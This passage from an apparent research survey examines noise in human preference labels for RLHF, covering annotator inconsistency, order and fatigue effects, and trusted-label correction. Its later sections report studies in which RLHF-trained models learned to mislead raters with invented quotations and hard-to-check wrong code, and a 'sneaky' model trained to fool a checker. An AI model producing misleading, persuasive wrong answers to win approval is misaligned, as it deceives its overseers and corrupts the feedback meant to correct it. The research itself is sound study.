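Zhang and colleagues also sorted samples of the diverging pairs by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Answer length was the most common, at 38 percent in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2. Formatting accounted for 20 and 32 percent, and ambiguous requests for 20 and 22 percent. Errors in an answer, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, accounted for 14 and 24 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotator mistakes.

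If so, disagreement depends on the pair, which is evidence against uniform noise. But three of the researchers did the sorting by judgment and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of just under 0.6. They also sorted only pairs on which annotators disagreed. If the pairs that annotators agreed on differ in length just as often, length may explain little of the disagreement.

*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) reports another manual review, of a subset of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of choices between answers, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness. It attributes most of the unreliability in the subset to differing criteria (25 percent) and to pairs in which both answers contained harmful suggestions (39 percent) or misinformation (36 percent). When both answers are bad, it may be unclear which one people should choose.

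### Flag rates presented as noise rates

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) gives estimated "noise ratios" for five common datasets.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Examples | Flagged | "Noise ratio" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | people | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
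| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and language model | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | people | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

The percentages come from running cleanlab, the confident learning software, and dividing the number of flagged examples by the total. Cleanlab flags labels that conflict with a model's predicted probabilities, so the percentages measure disagreement between labels and a model. They are calculated without anyone checking the flagged examples.

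Each example here is one prompt with one response. This format suits HelpSteer, where people scored each response for helpfulness, and PKU-SafeRLHF, where each response has a level of harm. HH-RLHF and SHP (a collection based on Reddit votes) instead record which of two responses people preferred. Presumably the preferred response counted as good and the other as bad. The model then has to predict whether a response was preferred without being given the other one.

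Confident learning can estimate a high noise ratio even when every choice is correct, because the model judges each response without seeing the one it was compared with. Suppose people compare randomly paired responses and always choose the better one. A response that is better than 30 percent of the others wins 30 percent of its comparisons, so a perfect model gives it a 30 percent probability of being labeled "good". When it wins, its "good" label looks like an error. If quality ranks are spread evenly, confident learning would estimate that 17 percent of all labels are wrong, although none are. The estimate gets closer to 50 percent as the two responses in each pair become more closely matched. The 47.77 percent for SHP is close to what a model would produce if it could not predict the labels at all.

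Differences of taste have the same effect. If 60 percent of people sincerely prefer answer A to answer B, a perfect model predicts A and contradicts the other 40 percent of the labels. A flag can therefore mean a wrong label, a weak model or a minority preference, and the software's output does not show which. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) describes earlier work that has the same problem because it treated a choice as possibly mislabelled when a reward model scored the rejected answer higher.

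A low rate is no easier to interpret, because it shows only that the labels are predictable. If annotators consistently favour long answers, a model that has learned this habit will rarely predict a label that differs from theirs. Pan and colleagues nevertheless take the low rates for HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF as evidence that these labels can serve as ground truth. They then flip up to 20 percent of the training labels and test how well reward models recover. Their method discards labels that clash with those of similar examples. The tests show that it can handle the added flips, but they do not show how many of the original labels were wrong.

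Pan and colleagues themselves argue that noise in preference data varies from example to example, but confident learning assumes class-conditional noise. The rates are not evidence against any noise model, because accurate labels and very different kinds of error could all produce them.

### The same person asked twice

Asking the same person a question twice measures that person's inconsistency, so stable differences in taste between people do not affect the result. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored personal information. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of these pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

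When people compared the same answers a second time, they preferred the same one 68.0 percent of the time. They did so 73.9 percent of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6 percent when they had called it slightly better. If there are no ties and each person has a fixed preference but makes independent mistakes at rate e, a person's two choices differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so 68 percent agreement implies a 20 percent error rate. The error rates for strong and slight preferences would be about 15 and 29 percent.

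More errors on close calls would fit the Bradley-Terry model better than a uniform noise model, but with so few pairs, chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers also chose pairs whose answers differed substantially, so people may be less consistent on ordinary pairs. Some of the "errors" could be changes of mind, but a mistake that someone makes both times counts as agreement.

Repeat tests on related tasks give broadly similar results. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of rhetorical habits in research papers, two annotators gave the same label on 61 and 67 of 80 hidden repeats. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of 0.54 for an annotator who re-rated some images after six months. Most of the changes were to an adjacent score.

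In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar two responses were. When they saw the same pair again, their judgments were highly consistent, even if the responses were in reverse order. Different people agreed much less about similarity of meaning, at 0.329 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If annotators agreed on the true answers and differed only through random mistakes, they would contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other. The results are therefore evidence against models that treat all disagreement as random flips, at least for similarity judgments.

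With both kinds of figure for the same items, we can estimate how much disagreement is stable. Let w be the probability that one person gives different answers on a repeat, and d the probability that two people really have opposite preferences. If random mistakes are independent and equally common for everyone, two people disagree with probability

d(1 − w) + (1 − d)w

For example, if people change their own answer 20 percent of the time when asked again (w) and two people disagree 32 percent of the time, then their stable judgments differ 20 percent of the time (d). This calculation does not show whether the stable differences are matters of taste or persistent mistakes, and it misses any mistake that everyone shares. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that widely used preference datasets rarely ask the same person to rate the same output twice, so w usually can't be estimated from them.

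### From non-attitudes to genuine preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether an annotator's response expresses a preference at all. They arrange responses on a spectrum:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference and responds only because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment. It contains some information about their values but may change with the wording.
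- A genuine preference reflects a real attitude and usually stays stable over time and across equivalent wordings.

A separate category, measurement artefacts, covers failures such as misreading the task. The idea of non-attitudes comes from research on public opinion. In 1964 Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question at different times gave essentially random answers.

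Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such instability in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. Of 683 candidate pairs of near-identical prompts, they found 136 (20 percent) where the same person's ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. But only 65 of the 136 involved the same response. In the others, the person may have had good reason to give different scores. In an appendix, they report a higher rate of 55 percent among 43,933 pairs at the same similarity cut-off, possibly because this larger set includes many more pairs with different responses.

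The strictest comparison left 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. The researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. These cases show that large inconsistencies occur, but not how common they are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of when a preference is plausible.

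#### Wording

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. The dataset includes three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered the same request in different words.

| Request | Mean rating, first wording | Mean rating, second wording | Ratings over 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of bank executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
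| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding reactor safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

These figures measure inconsistency within each person's ratings. For the app, many individuals changed their ratings a lot, but the changes nearly cancelled out, as random errors would. For the reactor, the second wording lowered the average by 15 points. Asking more people would not remove that shift, so it is evidence against models in which errors average to zero. However, a single researcher judged the wordings equivalent, and some annotators may have seen a real difference between them.

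#### Direction and filtering

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistent annotators are more permissive. Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others, and inconsistency correlated with mean harm rating at −0.65. They argue that this is evidence against treating inconsistency as symmetric noise around a common average.

This result uses a different measure: the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, divided by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. It does not compare answers to the same question, and a theme can include both mild and severe prompts. Someone who rates every self-harm prompt close to 100 looks consistent and strict, while someone who rates mild and severe prompts differently looks inconsistent and lenient. A real difference in standards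 could therefore produce at least part of the correlation.

To see the effect on majority decisions, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and classified a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They report that filtering out the highly inconsistent annotators flipped the classification of 18.6 percent of prompts. In an appendix, they count 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent half took part, and 11 when only the less consistent half did.

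The choice of annotators clearly matters for borderline prompts, but the flips are not corrections of known errors. Removing any group that rates higher or lower than average can push some prompts across the threshold. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

They suggest repeating about 5 percent of the items in future datasets as a cheap check. In their example, this adds 500 annotations and $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. Even with 20, a consistency rate of 68 percent has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so repeats would identify the least stable annotators but could not rank the rest precisely.

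### Order, format and fatigue

The order in which two answers appear should not affect which one people prefer. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a 5.1 percent difference in favour of the second answer. The annotators may have remembered the second answer better, but stronger models may also have written more of the second answers.

The question-and-answer network Stack Exchange provides a cleaner test of order effects because in August 2009 it began to list answers with equal scores in random order instead of by age. According to *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019), users were up to 30 percent more likely to choose an older answer when it came first than when the order was random. These were ordinary users rather than paid annotators, so the effect in preference datasets may differ in size.

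The form of the question also affects the labels. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared scores for individual answers with direct rankings and found that the two methods gave contradictory preferences in about 60 percent of the feedback. Neither method provides the true label, so this figure measures only the inconsistency between them. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which annotators labelled 40.0 percent of tweets as offensive when they answered two questions on one screen, but 33.8 percent in a version with a different question order.

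Style can also bias judgments of content. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that assertive wording distorted how many factual errors people thought a text contained. If many annotators react the same way, their errors are not conditionally independent.

Other errors depend on when someone makes the judgment. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, and the trend was clear for two of the three annotators. Agreement between them fell most steeply in the late batches. Fatigue could explain this, although the later batches might also have contained texts that were more alike.

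In the study of research papers, one annotator labelled 5.6 percent of recent papers "annoying" in one batch and 10.0 percent in a later batch, labelled on a different day. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that they tended to give texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones in a row.

Dawid and Skene's model gives each labeller one fixed transition matrix, so it cannot describe all of a labeller's labels if that person's standards change during the work.

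### Auditing the rater's state

Working conditions could change many labelers' standards at once. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation.

Suppose 20 percent of choices come from people in this state, and the state raises their probability of choosing the validating answer by 15 percentage points. The overall probability then rises by 3 points, say from 50 to 53 percent. More labels of the same kind would estimate the 53 percent more precisely but would not remove the bias. A Bradley-Terry reward model would turn the shift into a score advantage of 0.12 for the validating answer.

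Training a chatbot on that reward could amplify the shift. In theory, the odds of the validating answer grow by a factor of exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

Shared working conditions would also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1. Together they would provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. Nobody has directly measured such correlations among people who compare chatbot answers.

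The proposed audit examines models rather than annotators. It would use 200 prompts, some about trauma or loneliness, some neutral, and some on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. For each response, it would measure features such as how soon validation appears and the ratio of validation to advice. Finding these features much more strongly on distressing prompts than on neutral ones would fit the hypothesis.

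Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet tried the audit on data. They plan a pilot with three versions of the open model Tulu 3 8B, but it would test only whether the measures work. A direct test of the hypothesis would need records of what each annotator had seen and chosen over time, which companies do not usually publish. The proposal is therefore not yet evidence against any noise model. If the hypothesis is right, annotators under the same strain would make similar errors, which would violate the assumption of conditional independence.

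### When there is no single true label

The noise models described so far assume that each example has one true label, which may not be the case for some preferences. In one MultiPref pair, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift, and one answer has 356 words while the other has 53. Someone who wants a thorough answer and someone who wants a quick one can choose differently without either making a mistake. To apply a transition matrix, we would have to decide whose choice counts as the true label.

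*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) reserves the word "noise" for variation that hides a true label, for example because of lapses of attention or unclear guidelines. It treats disagreement as a signal worth recording when people must draw on their own beliefs and experiences. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. It also classifies disagreement by whether it comes from the data, the task or the annotators.

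The opposite approach keeps a single label and estimates it better. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) assume that each pair has a hidden true preference, which they estimate with a version of Dawid and Skene's method. They then give less weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree, but an evenly split pair still keeps half the maximum weight. They describe the hidden preference as a statistical summary, not an objectively correct answer.

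The summary can still penalise a minority. If 60 percent of annotators consistently prefer short answers and 40 percent prefer long ones, the method will probably rate short answers as better and the minority as unreliable. The minority's votes would then count for less on other questions too, including factual ones that these annotators judge well.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. These models were better than standard ones at identifying pairs on which annotators disagree, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Standard reward models predicted strong preferences even for these pairs, whether the researchers trained them on the majority's label or on every annotator's.

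Not all variation is worth preserving, though. The person who rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 was probably not expressing three different values. Asking the same question repeatedly can help separate this instability from lasting differences between people, but it cannot show whether a lasting difference is an error.

The share of labels that are wrong depends on the standard that developers choose. Suppose 60 percent of people consistently prefer a short answer and 40 percent a long one. If the standard is the majority's taste, 40 percent of the labels are wrong. If the developers decide that the long answer is better, 60 percent are wrong, and if each person's own taste is the standard, none are.

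## Checking human judgments against known answers

Once developers have chosen a standard, they can ask experts to apply it carefully to a sample of the data. If those labels are correct, the sample is ground truth, and developers can estimate T by counting. Suppose experts check 1,000 randomly chosen photographs and find that 500 show cats. If the volunteer labelled 50 of those "dog", the estimated error rate for cats is 10 percent. This method doesn't require anchor points or independent labellers.

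Trusted labels can also be used to test the class-conditional noise model. Suppose the sample includes 100 sharp photos of cats and 100 blurred ones, and the volunteer mislabelled 5 of the sharp photos and 35 of the blurred ones. If the true error rate were the same for both groups, the difference would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a gap of 30 points is strong evidence against the model. Similar error rates would be weaker evidence for the model, because rates can still vary within each group. For example, if the volunteer calls hairless cats dogs but only one cat in a hundred is hairless, a sample of 200 cats would include only about two hairless ones, too few to reveal the pattern.

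Some methods select a "clean" sample automatically instead of checking labels against known answers. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) notes that one could compute T directly from ground truth, but assumes that none is available. It instead picks a subset of the noisy data, trains a model on it, and uses the model's predictions in place of the true labels. As with the earlier methods that accept easily fitted labels, the subset can contain systematic mistakes, which the estimate of T will then miss.

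### Gold Loss Correction

Trusted examples often come from a separate collection and have no noisy labels to count. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks on Labels Corrupted by Severe Noise*, proposed a simple method for this case, called Gold Loss Correction:

1. Train a model on the noisy labels to estimate q(x).
2. Apply the model to the trusted examples of class i and average its predictions. The average is row i of T.
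3. Train a new model on all the data, using forward correction for the noisy examples and the ordinary loss for the trusted ones.

Unlike the anchor estimator, Gold Loss Correction averages over many examples that certainly belong to the class. For equal numbers of sharp and blurred cat images, it correctly gives an average error rate of 20 percent, while the anchor estimator gives 5 percent.

Step 2 assumes that once the features are known, the true label gives no further information about the noisy label. This holds if the features make the class certain, or if the labellers had no information beyond the features given to the model. Otherwise the method overestimates the noise. In the earlier example, where the second volunteer labels cat-like and dog-like photographs, a perfect model gives the label "cat" a probability of 0.75 for cat-like photographs and 0.35 for dog-like ones. Nine in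 ten cats are in the cat-like group, so the method estimates that the volunteer labels cats correctly at a rate of 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.71. If the volunteer also labelled the trusted photographs, a direct count would give the true rate of 0.8.

The table shows percent test error on CIFAR-10 when 5 percent of the images had trusted labels. Each figure is an average over noise levels from 0 to 100 percent.

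| Training method | Uniform noise | Flips to one other class |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted images only | 39.6 | 39.6 |
| All labels, no correction | 31.9 | 53.3 |
| Patrini and colleagues' estimate of T | 9.1 | 38.6 |
| Gold Loss Correction | 9.0 | 6.6 |

Trusted labels made almost no difference to the correction for uniform noise but a very large difference for flips. At flip rates above one half, most labels in a class are wrong in the same way, so it is impossible to tell from noisy labels alone which name belongs to which class, but a few trusted examples are enough to work it out. The estimate of T was good enough for most purposes. In a test on CIFAR-100, replacing it with the true matrix lowered the average error by only one percentage point.

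Hendrycks and colleagues also tested noise that depends on the image, by drawing labels from a poorly trained classifier that was right 40 percent of the time. With trusted labels for 1 percent of CIFAR-10, Gold Loss Correction had an error of 26.9 percent, compared with 28.3 percent without correction. With 10 percent trusted, its error fell to 19.2 percent, but distillation did slightly better at 17.8 percent. Distillation trains a model on the trusted labels and mixes its predictions with the noisy labels, so it does not need a single T.

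Other methods repeatedly test the model on the trusted set during training. In meta-learning, the algorithm adjusts its correction so that a model trained on the noisy data does better on the trusted examples. Hendrycks and colleagues compared their method, Gold Loss Correction, with an early meta-learning method by Mengye Ren and co-authors. On CIFAR-10, Gold Loss Correction had an average error of 6.9 percent, and the meta-learning method had 27.3 percent. *Sample Selection via Contrastive Fragmentation for Noisy Label Regression* (2025) lists later work that learns T by meta-learning, and a network with one output that predicts noisy labels to estimate T and another that predicts clean labels. These methods can make better use of a trusted set, but a small set still contains few examples of any particular kind.

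### What it costs to map the errors

If n checked items give an error rate p, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Estimating an error rate of 10 percent to within 2 percentage points therefore takes

n = 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.02² ≈ 865 checked items

Under class-conditional noise, that means 865 examples of each true class. To map instance-dependent noise, one could divide the data into 100 groups and estimate a rate in each, which takes about 86,500 items. The map would still not show variation within the groups, and about five of the 100 intervals would not contain the true rate.

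Checking a chatbot's answer carefully can take a long time. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that experienced programmers took a median of about 50 minutes to review one answer containing code. At that rate, 865 checks take about 720 hours, and 86,500 take about 72,000 hours, or roughly 40 years of full-time work.

Detecting that the noise varies takes much less data than mapping how it varies, as the example of the 200 cats showed. A model can also share information between groups, but that again requires an assumption about the form of the noise, such as smoothness.

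### How people judge answers that experimenters know to be wrong

An experimenter can also measure how often people misjudge answers whose correctness is already known. One way is to plant errors, as OpenAI did when it paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors from the same pool then reviewed the code. McAleese and colleagues report that language models caught substantially more of these bugs than the reviewers did. They attribute the reviewers' misses mainly to short reviews, followed by gaps in specialist knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

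In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in advice on everyday decisions, such as a plan to install a smart lock in two weeks when the user needed it within one week. Each of the 180 participants saw one correct answer and two faulty ones. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences.

| Share of answers accepted unchanged | No questions | Questions first |
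|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers** | 61% | 76% |
| **Faulty answers** | 39% | 52% |

The questions made people more willing to accept any answer, so both rows of T changed. Participants who had answered questions also spent less time reading, 55 seconds on average instead of 81. They accepted 60 percent of the faulty answers in which the error concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43 percent of those in which it concerned another topic. All these answers belong to the same true class, "faulty", so the two rates would be equal if the noise were class-conditional. The experimenters rotated the errors so that each appeared in both conditions, so differences between the errors themselves are unlikely to explain the gap.

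However, whether participants accepted an answer is an imperfect measure of whether they judged it correct. Some probably rejected correct answers as a matter of taste. In 24 percent of the cases where people later said they had noticed the error, they had left the faulty paragraph unchanged.

A third experiment used questions that most people cannot answer without help. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave each of 192 participants four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could consult a language model, which they knew was usually right. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly before the experiment. Participants' accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent after the conversation, but they would have scored 75 percent by always accepting the model's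 original answer.

Participants were wrong in 120 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong (62.5 percent), compared with about 18 percent of the cases where it had been right. An average error rate above one half means that the rate exceeded one half on at least some questions, which violates the bounded noise model. In a second study, participants became more confident in a model's wrong answers after researching them online.

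### Raters before and after training on approval

The most direct evidence on how training affects raters comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, on two tasks with known answers:

- In the reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The passages came from QuALITY, a dataset whose answer key rests on the judgment of three to five people with no time limit. Thirty-five raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them.
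- In the programming task, the model solved problems from APPS, a dataset with an average of 34 automatic tests per problem. A program counted as correct if it passed them all. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests of their own.

The training reward imitated human approval. For reading, one reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Raters judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had written each answer.

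| | Reading, specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rise in approval** | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| **Raters' error rate, before → after** | 42.9 → 58.5% | 40.8 → 48.2% | 31.3 → 45.7% |
| **Wrong answers approved, before → after** | 41.0 → 65.1% | 46.7 → 70.2% | 29.6 → 47.9% |

Training made the models hardly any more accurate, but raters approved their answers more often. The last row covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so its results don't just reflect a change in which questions the model failed. After training, raters approved about two thirds of the wrong answers in the reading task, whereas they would have approved about half by tossing a coin.

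The error rate rose for 71 to 90 percent of raters, depending on the setup, so a few gullible raters could not account for the increase. Raters did not make less effort either. They used the full three minutes for both versions in the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The difference was in the answers, as the trained model invented more convincing quotations and argued more consistently for wrong choices. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote.

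Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often, which suggests that imitating human approval was the cause.

#### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the original study's training setup was so unrealistic that it encouraged misleading answers. They examined the code and found that it cut off the passages in the reading task so early that, by their estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passage at all. Under these conditions, a model can learn to sound correct but can hardly learn to answer correctly.

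Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward model with a newer language model, the full passages and written-out reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent instead of staying flat. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern seems to have depended on other details of the setup too. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

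*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that many developers still cut off long inputs, and that their own team withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article. Developers with small budgets may indeed cut off inputs. But Wen and colleagues had presented their setup as standard practice, and their paper did not mention that inputs were cut off or that the passage was withheld.

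The human measurements still hold, because people judged the trained models' answers less accurately, whatever led the models to write them. But the critique weakens the claim that ordinary training would have an effect this large, especially for reading. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problems, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

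### Why an earlier estimate goes out of date

These results matter for anyone who measures raters' error rates once and then uses them throughout training. Suppose 40 percent of a model's programs are correct, and raters approve 80 percent of the correct ones and 29.6 percent of the wrong ones, or 49.8 percent overall. After training, the model is no more accurate, but raters now approve 47.9 percent of its wrong programs, which raises overall approval to 60.7 percent. Correcting this figure with the old error rates gives (0.607 − 0.296)/(0.8 − 0.296), or 62 percent correct programs, when the true share is still 40 percent.

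Even if the raters have not changed and each possible answer has a fixed error rate, T(x), training may shift the model towards answers that people tend to misjudge. A complete map of T(x) would still be valid, but a trusted sample from the old model contains few of these answers. Optimising for approval makes this problem worse than an ordinary change in the data would, because it favours the wrong answers that raters approve.

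Error rates can also rise when a model isn't trained for approval. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to solve school mathematics problems and rewarded only correct final answers. Its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable, and contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. Solutions can be hard to check without being persuasive, so this result is consistent with that of Wen and colleagues, whose correctness-trained models were less likely to mislead when wrong.

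Training a model can also lower the error rates of people who judge its output. Kirchner and colleagues trained a small model to check solutions and rewarded a larger model for solutions that were correct and convincing to the checker. Over several rounds, people became better at judging these solutions. The same training produced a "sneaky" version of the larger model, rewarded for wrong solutions that fooled the checker, and people became worse at judging those. The researchers describe the human test of the sneaky version as potentially flawed, so the second result is less certain.

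A developer who wants current error rates therefore has to check new samples throughout training. At 865 items per estimate, estimating one error rate in each of ten rounds takes 8,650 checks.

### From checkable tasks to the rest

Human feedback is most useful where no answer key exists, so error rates from reading tests and programming puzzles may not apply there. Wen and colleagues expect their findings to generalise because people have similar weaknesses on other tasks. That is a reasonable argument for the direction of the effect but not its size. Even in their own two tasks, the starting error rates differed by more than 10 percentage points.

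Planted errors can extend the tests to tasks without an answer key, since whoever plants an error knows where it is. The measured rate at which raters miss errors depends on which errors are planted. In a pilot study by Zheng and colleagues, 21 people each saw one answer that broke a stated requirement and one that contradicted its source. Six found the first error and one found the second. McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs were harder to spot and more severe on average than bugs that raters had caught in ordinary work. The caught bugs are also unrepresentative, because someone had already noticed them. Neither planted bugs nor previously caught ones give the rate at which raters miss a model's natural errors.

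Another approach, used by Recchia and colleagues, is to choose questions that are hard for the raters but not for the experimenters. This simulates having to judge a model that knows more than the rater does. They found that raters in this position often defer to the model. The method still requires somebody to know the answer.

### When the trusted labels share the mistakes

The experts who supply the trusted labels may make the same mistakes as the raters. Suppose raters are wrong on 10 percent of items, and the experts make the same mistake on a fifth of those but are otherwise right. Comparing the two sets of labels would give an error rate of 8 percent for the raters. If the experts instead made mistakes on 2 percent of two-choice items, independently of the raters, the comparison would give 11.6 percent. Checking more items would not correct either estimate.

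Results from ChatGPT's training data suggest that second opinions miss errors. McAleese and colleagues looked at answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When a second contractor rated such answers without help, only 6 percent received a rating low enough to indicate a substantial problem. In another test, a language model wrote critiques, and contractors reviewed the answers in which it claimed to have found a problem. They agreed that the problem was substantial in 24 percent of cases. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second test included only answers the model had flagged. Its critiques may also have led some reviewers to accept problems that did not exist.

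The best check on human judgments is a standard that does not rely on the same kind of judgment. A test can show that a program fails even when the program looks convincing, although a program can pass every test and still contain a bug. A planted error is known because someone put it there. The answer key for QuALITY is more likely to share the raters' mistakes, since it comes from people reading the same passages, but those people had no time limit and several of them had to agree. There is no such standard for a question of taste, such as the choice between the two necklaces.
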